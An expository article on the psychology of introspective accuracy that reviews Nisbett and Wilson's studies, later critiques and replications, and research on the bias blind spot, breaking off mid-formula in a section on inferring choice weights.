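# How accurately people introspect on their own reasoning

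## What counts as introspecting on reasoning, and how accuracy is measured

Psychologists have tested how accurately people introspect on their own reasoning by comparing people's explanations, such as why they took a job or how they solved a puzzle, with independent evidence of what drove the behaviour. The results range from near-perfect accuracy to none, partly because researchers asked people to report different things and established the truth in different ways.

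Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that an outside observer cannot. A man who discovers that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror is not introspecting, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), most philosophers require at least that introspection produce judgements only about one's own mind, and about what is going on there now or went on a moment ago. They disagree over whether the judgement must also be direct, whether it must detect a state that existed before the person introspected, and whether it must take effort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* starts by defining introspection more loosely, as the process by which someone forms beliefs about her own mental states. Read literally, that would include guessing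 one's own motives from what people usually want, which makes the definition too broad for testing accuracy. The neutral term "verbal report" covers anything a person says about her own thinking, whether or not it rests on introspection.

The research also distinguishes between process and product. The process is the set of operations that lead to a thought or answer, and the product is the thought or answer itself. People can recall their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they found it, they can usually say only that it came to them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an acquaintance who thought he could explain it. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was also his mother's maiden name. But this was only an earlier product, and he still hadn't explained how his uncle's name came to him. Many descriptions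 of "process" are similar chains of products. Such a chain may be most of what anyone wants to know about a long calculation, but a snap judgement may have no chain to describe.

### Four things a person can report

Suppose Anna, a recruiter, reads an application and gives it 14 points out of 20. If a colleague asks what mental steps she took, she has to remember a single episode, in which she looked at the last job, noticed a two-year gap, wondered about it and let it go.

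He could instead ask Anna what rule or strategy she follows. Her answer would be a claim about many files, and Ericsson and Simon (1980) observed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can arrive at such a claim in more than one way. Anna may know her procedure and recall it, or she may remember a few files and generalise from them. If she generalises, her answer can be wrong even if every memory is accurate.

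Identifying the factors that influenced the score is harder. If Anna says the gap lowered the score by two points, she is claiming that she would have given the same file a 16 without the gap. She never read that version, and nothing she thought while scoring shows how she would have scored it. She may also never have thought of some factors as influences, such as the quality of the file she read just before.

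Finally, the colleague could ask her whether the score is right. Her confidence may follow the quality of her judgements closely even if she has no idea how she makes them.

Researchers who seem to disagree about introspection are sometimes asking people to report different items from this list. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, described a method in which a beeper goes off at unexpected moments and the wearer describes what he was experiencing at that instant, without having to explain what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson, whose studies concern causes, granted that their evidence did not show that people could never be accurate. They wrote that showing this would take procedures such as interrupting a process while it ran or coaching people in introspection, and Hurlburt replied that his method does both. The Stanford Encyclopedia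 of Philosophy suggests that the causes of our judgements may not be the sort of thing introspection reaches, in which case errors about them leave our knowledge of present sensations and attitudes untouched. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, but it does show that people's errors about what influenced their reasoning cannot be counted as errors about its steps.

### The early quarrels

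In 1830, before psychology had laboratories, Auguste Comte objected that a thinker cannot split himself in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. William James proposed looking back on the thought immediately afterwards. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded experimental psychology at Leipzig, thought that trained observers could watch simple processes such as perception without disrupting them, but he kept complex thinking out of the laboratory. He reportedly did not trust observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials.

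Oswald Külpe, once Wundt's assistant, dropped that restriction at Würzburg in the first decade of the twentieth century. His group gave people complex tasks and had them describe their thinking afterwards. Many described thoughts that came with no image or sensation. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, held that conscious thought consists of sensations, images and feelings, and he attributed the Würzburg findings to faulty observation. Titchener was careful about the method. He had written a training manual of some 1,600 pages, and in *The Schema of Introspection* (1912) he called the term "highly equivocal". But both laboratories had only introspective reports, with no other kind of evidence that could have shown either side was mistaken. According to The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006), Hurlburt later revisited the debate and concluded that the subjects had agreed with one another more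 than the standard account allows. He had a stake in the debate because he had found imageless thoughts in his own beeper studies.

Behaviourists used the stalemate as an argument for abandoning introspection, and from the 1910s they confined psychology to stimuli and responses. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that they were not quite consistent, since they accepted a subject's "yes" or key press as hard data but distrusted whatever the same subject said on the way to the answer. Karl Lashley allowed in 1923 that introspection might be used for a preliminary survey, provided that objective measurement followed.

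When psychologists resumed studying mental processes in the 1960s, George Miller and Ulric Neisser gave doubts about introspection their modern form. Miller wrote in 1962 that what appears spontaneously in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". Neisser wrote in 1967 that the processes that construct our perceptions never appear in consciousness, though their products do, and he suggested that the same is true of higher mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson were sympathetic, but they noticed that neither man had data on judgement or problem solving. Both were extrapolating from perception and memory, where people can't say how they do it. But people answer fluently when asked why they like a colleague, which means either that they have access to their reasons or that the fluency comes from somewhere else.

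### Where the truth comes from

To decide between those possibilities, a researcher needs evidence independent of the report. Cognitive scientists now treat reports as data to explain rather than accept at face value. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*, when a person's account conflicts with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence, the consensus is to favour the model. Researchers have obtained independent evidence in three main ways.

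Experimenters can test what influences a judgment by varying one factor at random. For example, they can add a spelling mistake to randomly chosen copies of an application. The difference in average score between copies with and without the mistake is the effect of the mistake, because nothing else separates the two sets systematically. Psychologists can then ask the raters how much the mistake mattered and compare their answers with the measured effect. But experimenters often show each version to different people, as Nisbett and Wilson mostly did, so they measure only the average effect across a group. A rater whose report differs from that average may be right about herself. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that a factor they had manipulated may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so subjects who called something else more important may have been correct.

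Fitting a model to a person's choices gives a truth for that person alone. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between two homes, or two films, that differed on nine attributes. In the standard model a chooser gives each option a total value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x is how the option scores on an attribute and w is the attribute weight, a number for how strongly that attribute drives the choice. Take only two attributes, with weights of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.2) gets 0.715, a small one with a fine kitchen (0.4 and 0.9) gets 0.48, and the chooser takes the large one. The researcher works backwards from the choices to the weights that reproduce them best, and compares these with the weights the person claims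 to have used.

This method is only as accurate as its model of how people choose. Earlier studies assumed that everybody weighs and adds in this way, whereas Morris and colleagues also fitted shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. They checked the method on simulated choosers whose weights they knew. They still had to assume that a participant keeps the same weights throughout and that attributes do not interact. They think any misfit adds noise, so people's real accuracy is at least as high as the measured accuracy. That is right for random errors, but a systematic error in the model could make the measured accuracy too high or too low.

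Checking a report of reasoning steps requires traces left during the thinking, such as response times, eye movements, or the order of moves in a puzzle. Ericsson and Simon proposed treating verbal reports as one more such trace, with no special authority. If someone says after solving a problem that he used subgoals, that proves little, because he could say so without consulting any memory of the solution. But if he immediately names specific subgoals that are relevant to the problem and fit the other evidence of how he solved it, his answer is hard to explain unless he remembers the steps. The traces are rarely enough on their own. For example, an eye tracker can show that Anna read the applicant's grades, but not how she interpreted them.

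Reports that an answer is right are the easiest to score when there is an answer key, but there is no answer key for a preference between two homes.

### The observer test

An accurate report does not show that the person reached it by introspection. Psychologists had long equated awareness with correct verbal report, but Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is also more accurate than the reports of observers given just a general description of the stimulus and the response. They reasoned that everyone has causal theories, general beliefs about what usually causes what, and can apply them to their own case without looking inward. For example, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be relying only on a general belief about why people enjoy parties.

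In an invented example of the test, Anna and a second recruiter, Ben, each score several hundred applications in which a computer has randomly varied four features. Because the variation is random, researchers can measure how many points each feature adds to or takes from each recruiter's scores. Both recruiters then say how much they think each feature mattered. A group of observers, who know only what the task was, guess how much each feature would matter to a recruiter.

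| Feature | Anna: true effect | Anna's report | Ben: true effect | Ben's report | Observers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | +3 | +3 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Good grades | +2 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| Spelling mistake | −2 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Early place in the pile | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The correlation between a column of reports and a column of true effects measures how well the two patterns agree, from −1 to 1. The calculation subtracts each column's mean from its entries, multiplies the paired differences and adds up the products, then divides that total by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. This gives 15/√(14 × 18), or 0.94, for Anna and 10/√(8 × 14), also 0.94, for Ben. The observers' guesses correlate 0.96 with the effects on Anna and 0.32 with the effects on Ben.

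So the two recruiters are equally accurate about themselves, and very accurate. Yet strangers who have never met Anna describe her slightly better than she does, and she could have produced her whole report by asking what makes a good application. Ben is odd. Grades count for more with him than experience, and a spelling mistake slightly helps. The strangers miss this and he mostly gets it. Only Ben's report is evidence of privileged access, which means information about one's own states that outsiders lack. (Four features are far too few for a verdict on a real person. Even with nine attributes, Morris and colleagues called their correlations for individuals noisy and relied on the distribution across people.)

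If participants are more accurate than observers, the significance of that result depends on what the observers knew. Ben saw his own scores as he gave them, so he could have inferred his habits from the scores, just as an observer could. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each observer with one participant, showed the observer all of that participant's choices, and paid the observer for accuracy so that lack of effort would not explain poor performance. For the same purpose, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker for his weights before he sees any of the stocks, or asking him what weights the broker at the next desk uses. If those answers predict his judgements as well as his later report of his own weights does, the report has added nothing.

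The test has a weakness in each direction. Equal accuracy does not prove that participants and observers reached their answers in the same way. Anna may have had access to her reasons while the observers relied on a theory. Nisbett and Wilson inferred a common method from the close agreement between participants and observers in their own data. Shared errors support that inference better than shared correct answers do. Anna and the observers all give the place in the pile a zero, as one would expect if they were all using the same theory of recruitment. But even that shows only that introspection did not improve her answer. She may still have had some access to her reasons and let the theory overrule it.

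Explaining one's own judgment more accurately than an observer does not prove introspection either. Ben may remember an earlier argument about his fondness for scruffy applications, and that memory is private, but it does not show him how he reasoned this time. Nisbett and Wilson foresaw this problem. A man may know from experience that he hates strangers who slap him on the back, and an 18-year-old will explain her enjoyment of a loud party better than a 40-year-old observer whose theories about loud bands come from another generation. People also know what they were attending to and what they intended. That knowledge is introspective in the ordinary sense, but it concerns the contents of the mind, and someone can use it to make a better guess about causes without perceiving them.

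Morris and colleagues found that participants did outperform their observers, but they accept that private knowledge of this kind could in principle explain the gap. They propose a harder test, in which researchers change the way people choose using something whose effect nobody would predict, such as a subtle visual cue, and see whether people can report how the way they choose has changed. People couldn't infer the answer from a theory about people in general or from what they already knew about themselves.

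## How people explain what influenced their judgments

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a problem and a hint that few of them recognised as one, then asked how they had found the solution. He had hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and he told people to tie the ends together. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People soon thought of lengthening one of the cords, and after each solution Maier told them to find another. Most could not find the hardest solution unaided. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other cord.

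Maier immediately asked people how the idea had come to them. They answered that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river, with images of monkeys in trees. When Maier kept questioning them, slightly less than a third said that they had used the moving cord. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a decoy, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found helped nobody. All of these people said that the decoy had helped them and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

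In their 1977 review, Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even the people who named the right hint had identified it by introspection, because people who were also given a decoy preferred the decoy. A twirling weight looks more like the solution than a moving cord does. But Maier used only one puzzle, and it was spatial, so people may have had trouble putting their thinking into words. Nisbett and Wilson raised this objection themselves and ran a series of small studies on more ordinary judgments to address it.

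They also wanted to rule out a less interesting failure, in which people can't name a cause because they never noticed it. In a 1975 experiment, William Wilson played sequences of tones into one ear while people followed a voice in the other. People said they had heard no tones and could not tell the old sequences from new ones, yet they liked the old ones better. In the new studies, participants plainly knew about both the possible influence and their own response, and only had to say whether one had affected the other.

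### Influences that people missed

In one study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. The experimenters had chosen some of the pairs to prompt particular answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. All eight of these pairs made the target answers more common, raising their average frequency from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

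The same percentages make it hard to say that any one student's explanation is wrong. Suppose 100 students learn the ocean pair and 100 do not, and that 20 students in the first group and 10 in the second answer "Tide." About ten of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway, perhaps only because their mothers buy it, but nobody can tell which ten.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared totals. When they asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced (ten, in the example). The results ranged from 0% to 244%. For some words, no students reported an influence, and for others, many more reported one than had probably been influenced. If students had been detecting the influence, the figure should have stayed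 near 100%.

The best-known result came by accident, from a failed attempt to influence shoppers through the smell of clothes. In what was presented as a consumer survey, researchers asked 378 passers-by to compare four different nightgowns and 52 to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each shopper said which article was the best quality and why. Shoppers favoured the right-most article, and with the stockings they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer were mad.

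Another study examined the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgments of their particular traits. Participants watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. He acted warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. The ratings of his mannerisms are weak evidence of a halo effect, because he may well have moved differently when acting cold. The ratings of his appearance are stronger evidence, because his face is unlikely to have changed.

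In an unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky, 60 students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some of them first learned what one randomly chosen person had done. Knowing this shifted their guesses strongly towards that person's behaviour in some cases and not at all in others, but students reported relying on it moderately every time. This is better evidence of poor introspection than a flat denial would be, because students who were merely embarrassed to admit an influence would still have had some reason to admit more of it where it was large.

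### Influences that people imagined

In three of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people reported being influenced by things that had little or no effect on them. In the largest, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read the whole scene, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. Removing the passages changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passages predicted almost exactly the effect that the other readers reported.

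Ninety students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities, some with a power saw running in the hall and some with the projector out of focus. Neither had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the out-of-focus film said the same about the focus, a result Nisbett and Wilson called their one demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. In the remaining study, 75 men predicted how much electric shock they would accept. Reading that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" made no difference to their predictions, though most of the men who read this said it had influenced them.

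These studies are weaker than the ones on missed influences. Showing readers a passage and asking how it affected them encourages them to say that it did, and the experimenter had apologised for the viewing conditions before asking about the film. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that such pressures could have contributed to the answers. The passage about the crib may also have had little room to raise the ratings. If most readers already rated a drowned baby near the top of the scale, their ratings could not show a further increase in what they felt.

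### Where the answers come from

Participants' mistakes about what had influenced them resembled the mistakes of people who had not taken part, and Nisbett and Wilson took this as a clue to how people explain their judgments. Bibb Latané and John Darley had shown in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and participants always said no. People who only heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which pairs would work correlated positively with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual effects.

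Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and outsiders were both judging how plausible a cause sounded. They listed several possible sources of people's causal theories. Some theories are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are shared cultural assumptions, such as the belief that flowers please people. Still others come from personal observation, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100. People who have no theory can improvise one from resemblance. Most people associate a messy crib with a neglected child, so the crib seems likely to upset a reader, but they don't associate the position of a pair of stockings with how good they are.

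Reports should therefore be accurate when the true cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger hits a man and walks off, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson explained a body of research on learning in the same way. In those experiments, a person says words aloud, the experimenter murmurs "uh huh" after each plural noun, for example, and the person starts saying more plurals. Early researchers thought participants did not notice the connection, but later researchers questioned them at length and found that everyone who had learned could report it. Hardly anything else happens in these sessions, so participants have few other causes to name. In 1969 Rosenfeld and Baer disguised the connection by letting the participant believe that he was the experimenter, and participants no longer reported it, even when pressed hard.

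The theory also implies that people should overlook certain kinds of influence, such as the order in which they saw things and the contrast with whatever came just before. They should overlook things that did not happen, such as a colleague never saying anything friendly, even when that is the main reason they sense dislike. They should also overlook tone of voice and posture, for which they have few words. They should look for causes as large as the effect. Insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett had interviewed, for example, blamed stress or even neurosis and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette at bedtime. Reports should also become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the real influence and substitute a likely one.

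People don't feel they are guessing when they explain their judgments this way. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people feel sure of a cause when it is salient and plausible and has few competitors, whether or not it had any effect. They called this "eminently testable", but in 1977 their only test was to ask readers to consult their own experience, even though their article argued against relying on introspection. They argued more convincingly that experience can fail to correct a mistaken explanation. An insomniac who blames stress will always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during his most stressful week, he can decide that he must have been exhausted.

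### The job applicant

To support the theory, researchers had to show that the same people were accurate about some judgments and inaccurate about others, for reasons the researchers had predicted. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran such an experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson reported in the review. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five factors: whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled a cup of coffee at her interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged how much they liked her, how sympathetic she would be to clients, and how intelligent and flexible she was. They also said how each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw a file answered the same questions about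 factors described in a sentence.

Nisbett and Bellows expected the readers to correctly identify what influenced their judgments of intelligence, because everyone learns what is supposed to indicate it. They expected the readers to be wrong about what influenced their other judgments, partly because earlier research had found influences that few people would guess. For example, people rate a stranger more favourably when they expect to meet her.

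| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The observers' predictions about the intelligence judgment correlated .98 with the true effects, so the readers' near-perfect score on it was not evidence that they had introspected. The observers were about as inaccurate as the readers on the other three judgments, and the two groups' agreement on wrong answers is the most persuasive part of the experiment.

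These correlations are less reliable than they look, though, because each compares averages for only five factors. By the standard formula, a correlation of .11 over five points has a 95% confidence interval from about −.86 to .90, and the interval for .94 extends down to .34. A single factor with a large effect could also produce most of a high correlation, as superb credentials may have done for intelligence. Because each woman read only one version of the file, the averages would also have hidden any reader who accurately reported her own unusual reactions.

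### What the critics disputed

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also said they were bad at choosing them, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter. Their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports, which makes the selection less unfair than it sounds. This result also fits their theory, since two professional psychologists with only theories to go on did no better than anyone else. But a collection of surprising cases still cannot show how often people are wrong about ordinary ones.

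Some of the denials may not have been sincere either. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued more broadly that the data did not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants can infer what answer the researcher wants or would find acceptable. They also called the review of earlier research selective and objected that the comparison with observers confounded the test. If participants and observers respond to the same cues in the question, they will agree whether or not the participants have access to their reasons.

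Smith and Miller had replied earlier, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). In the abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, they accuse Nisbett and Wilson of using the wrong statistical tests, defining causality incorrectly and stating their position in a way that no evidence could refute. The last charge is partly right. Nisbett and Wilson can attribute a wrong report to a bad theory and a correct one to a good theory. They compared people with observers to avoid this problem, but they also allowed that people might do better than observers through private knowledge alone, which left few results that could count against them. Still, if the readers in the job-applicant study had been right about the coffee and the car accident where observers were wrong, it would have been much harder to maintain that the two groups were doing the same thing.

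Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected that the position of the stockings was correlated with shoppers' choices but may not have caused them. Shoppers may have examined the stockings one after another from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves guessed that shoppers hold off on choosing what they see early in favour of what they see later. A shopper who goes from left to right and follows a rule like "switch if the next pair is at least as good" will end up with the right-most of four identical pairs. If the interviewer asks whether position influenced her, she can honestly say no, because she was comparing quality, and position only determined which pair she compared last.

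This objection shows that the interviewers asked about the wrong thing, but not that the shoppers knew what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson don't report any shopper saying that she had kept switching to the next pair because it was no worse. They list knit, sheerness and weave as plausible reasons for liking stockings, but these could not have distinguished identical pairs. A shopper might still have been right in a narrower sense if the last pair looked sheerer to her and she chose it for that reason. She would then have known what she was responding to, but not why it looked that way.

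*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the stocking case, uses this distinction to argue more generally that sceptics have treated the causes of a mental process as the target of introspection, when the target should be the process itself, and have confused introspecting on a decision with reasoning about it or remembering it afterwards. Both points are fair objections to citing the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy. They are weaker objections to the narrower conclusion of 1977, that people asked a few seconds or minutes later could not say what had swayed them. People who ask why a shopper, a juror or a recruiter made a decision usually want to know its causes.

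Newell and Shanks criticized more than the stocking study. They thought psychologists in general had exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks were right about poor measures of awareness but understated the evidence for such influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worried that unwary readers would conclude that decisions are never influenced unconsciously.

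### The evidence from dissonance experiments

Much of the 1977 review drew on experiments that other psychologists had run for other purposes. Many concerned cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. If the researcher stresses that they are free to refuse, they cannot tell themselves they had no choice, and according to the theory they relieve the discomfort by coming to like the policy more.

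Related experiments manipulated what people believed about the causes of their feelings. Storms and Nisbett (1970) gave insomniacs a placebo and told some of them that it would make them alert and speed up their hearts. These people reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and worried less about their lives. Others, who expected the pill to relax them, took 42% longer. When the researchers asked why their sleep had changed, people mentioned exams, girlfriends and the day of the week, and almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill. Nisbett and Schachter (1966) used a similar pill in a study of electric shocks. The pill led people to tolerate four times as much current, but only 3 of 12 said they had attributed any of their symptoms to it.

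When researchers explained their hypotheses to participants, the participants often denied having reasoned that way. Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that his participants typically found the theory plausible and thought it probably described many others, but not themselves. Nisbett and Wilson were certain that the process had occurred and concluded that the participants were unaware of it. But the participants may have been right that it had not occurred. Smith and Miller pointed out that the 1977 argument was convenient for the theories involved. Participants' reports had failed to support those theories, but if people cannot report on their mental processes, that failure is not evidence against the theories.

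Nisbett and Wilson answered that even if the theories were wrong about the process, the experiments had varied a factor at random and behaviour had changed, so participants who did not mention that factor had missed a real influence. This argument holds only if the change in behaviour was real.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most participants wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. Some of them were first reminded that they could refuse, and others were simply told to write. The remaining participants got the same reminder but wrote about other topics. As intended, those who got the reminder before arguing for the policy felt freer to decline, rating their freedom at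 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for those who were simply told to write. But the two groups' attitudes towards the policy moved by almost the same amount, 1.00 point with the reminder and 0.97 without it. The attitudes of participants who wrote about other topics moved by 0.47.

The freedom to refuse, which dissonance researchers had long treated as essential, had no detectable effect on attitudes. This also undermines much of the older evidence about introspection, because a student in the 1960s who denied that free choice had affected her opinion of a policy may have been correct. Writing the arguments did have a small effect, but researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that people persuade themselves by thinking of good arguments, so a student who gave that reason might also have been right.

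Nisbett and Wilson had also pointed out that in most of these experiments participants did not report feeling any different from the control group, even when they behaved differently. Small samples could explain part of that. Vaidis and colleagues note that many classic studies had about 20 people in each group. In their much larger sample, people who wrote against their opinions reported more discomfort and conflict than people who wrote about other topics. The difference in discomfort was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which a study with groups of 20 would usually miss.

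The replication covered only one procedure, so it didn't test the findings about sleeping pills or shocks. It also doesn't challenge what may be the most striking result in this part of the review, from Goethals and Reckman (1973). They recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools, and a week or two later put them in discussion groups with a well-prepared student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came out against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check them. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their minds. This is a failure of memory rather than of insight into causes, but people can't explain a change of opinion if they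 don't know it has happened.

### Knowing one's own biases

In 2002, Emily Pronin and colleagues described several biases to people and asked them how susceptible they and the average American were. People rated themselves as less susceptible, a tendency that Pronin called the bias blind spot. If people judged themselves with theories about people in general, they should have rated themselves about as biased as everyone else.

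Pronin's explanation was an introspection illusion, in which people put too much trust in what they find when they look inward. If Anna, the recruiter, wonders whether an applicant's good looks raised his score, she searches her memory for a thought such as "he is handsome, so he must be capable", does not find one, and concludes that his looks had no effect. When she wonders the same about a colleague, she can't search his thoughts, so she considers how people usually behave and decides that looks probably did sway him. Her search is sincere, but a halo effect does not work through a thought of that kind, so not finding one is very little evidence that she was unaffected. This explanation adds to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people asked about their reasons often do not look inward at all. In Pronin's account, people do look, and they treat finding nothing as evidence that they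 were not influenced.

The explanation implies that the blind spot should shrink for faults that people can easily observe in themselves, such as procrastination or a fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues found no difference between self and others for such faults, but their studies averaged only 55 participants. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the work in three preregistered experiments with 969 people. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. They also rated themselves as having fewer of the observable faults, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was larger for biases, as Pronin had predicted. This supports her explanation but doesn't settle it, because being biased may also sound more irrational than procrastinating,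 which would give people who want to feel rational more reason to deny being biased.

In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) compared several explanations for why people see themselves as less biased than others. They ran two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases, and the blind spot appeared for every bias. In the larger experiment, participants rated the average respondent's susceptibility to bias at 4.73 on a seven-point scale and their own at 4.20. In the other experiment, participants also rated how much they had tried to examine their own or the other person's thoughts, and how much they had considered how people generally behave.

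In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler had asked the same questions and found that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though only somewhat less so for themselves. The more a participant favoured introspection for herself in particular, the larger her blind spot tended to be, but this accounted for about 1% of the differences between people. Both findings depend on people's reports of how they reached a judgment, and the accuracy of such reports is itself in question.

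Mandel and colleagues favoured a conversational explanation. Before giving their ratings, participants read that people show the bias. It would be odd to contradict this statement when rating the average person, but it implies nothing about any particular reader. Consistent with this explanation, 74.4% of participants in the larger experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, while 49.6% rated themselves above it, and self-ratings varied more. These results support the explanation only weakly. Individuals differ more than averages do, so self-ratings should vary more on almost any account, and the higher ratings for others are the same blind spot the explanation is meant to account for. A better test would be to leave out the statement that people are biased and see whether the gap between ratings of self and others disappears.

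Pronin's own 2002 study provides more telling evidence. People rated one of their parents as no more biased than themselves on nearly every item, even though they have no more access to a parent's thoughts than to a stranger's. This is hard to explain with the introspection illusion, but easy to explain with the conversational explanation or the simpler idea that people judge their parents kindly.

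The blind spot is a finding about averages, so some people who think they are less biased than average may be right. In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues gave participants tasks that measured six of the biases. For all but the halo effect, people with a large blind spot for a bias were not detectably less prone to it. More able participants had slightly larger blind spots, but lower actual bias did not explain why.

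Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* by asking people about tasks they had just done. Mandel and colleagues had asked about general tendencies, which people can answer from their opinion of themselves. In the two newer studies, 727 people did a series of tasks that each induced one of 11 classic biases. In an anchoring task, for example, estimates shift towards an arbitrary number, and in a decoy task an inferior third option makes one of the other two look better. Participants then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, their reports correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the actual influence, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

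Correlations of that size mean the reports account for between 9% and 20% of the variation in actual influence, so people recognized some of the influence but missed most of it. Each person was scored on at most eleven biases, so some of the near-perfect scores are presumably luck. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that people have no awareness of their biases. How strongly it counts against Nisbett and Wilson depends on what people based their reports on. If they knew only that anchors generally have more effect than decoys, a causal theory would be enough, and observers could do as well. But a theory about people in general would predict the same influence for everyone. If the participants whom the anchor moved most also reported the most influence, they must have used some information about themselves, even if it was only the memory of how close their estimate had come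 to the anchor.

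## How well people know the weights and rules behind their choices

People choosing a home mean to consider features such as its size and the noise in its street, and afterward they can usually say which features mattered most. Anchors and decoys, by contrast, sway people who never meant to consider them.

Psychologists check people's reports of the weights behind their choices by fitting weights to a long series of those choices or ratings, a method called policy capturing. According to *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, researchers include more features than anyone could fully process, because real decisions involve that many.

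### Working back from choices to weights

When someone chooses between options A and B, the usual model gives the chance that she takes A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), where D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

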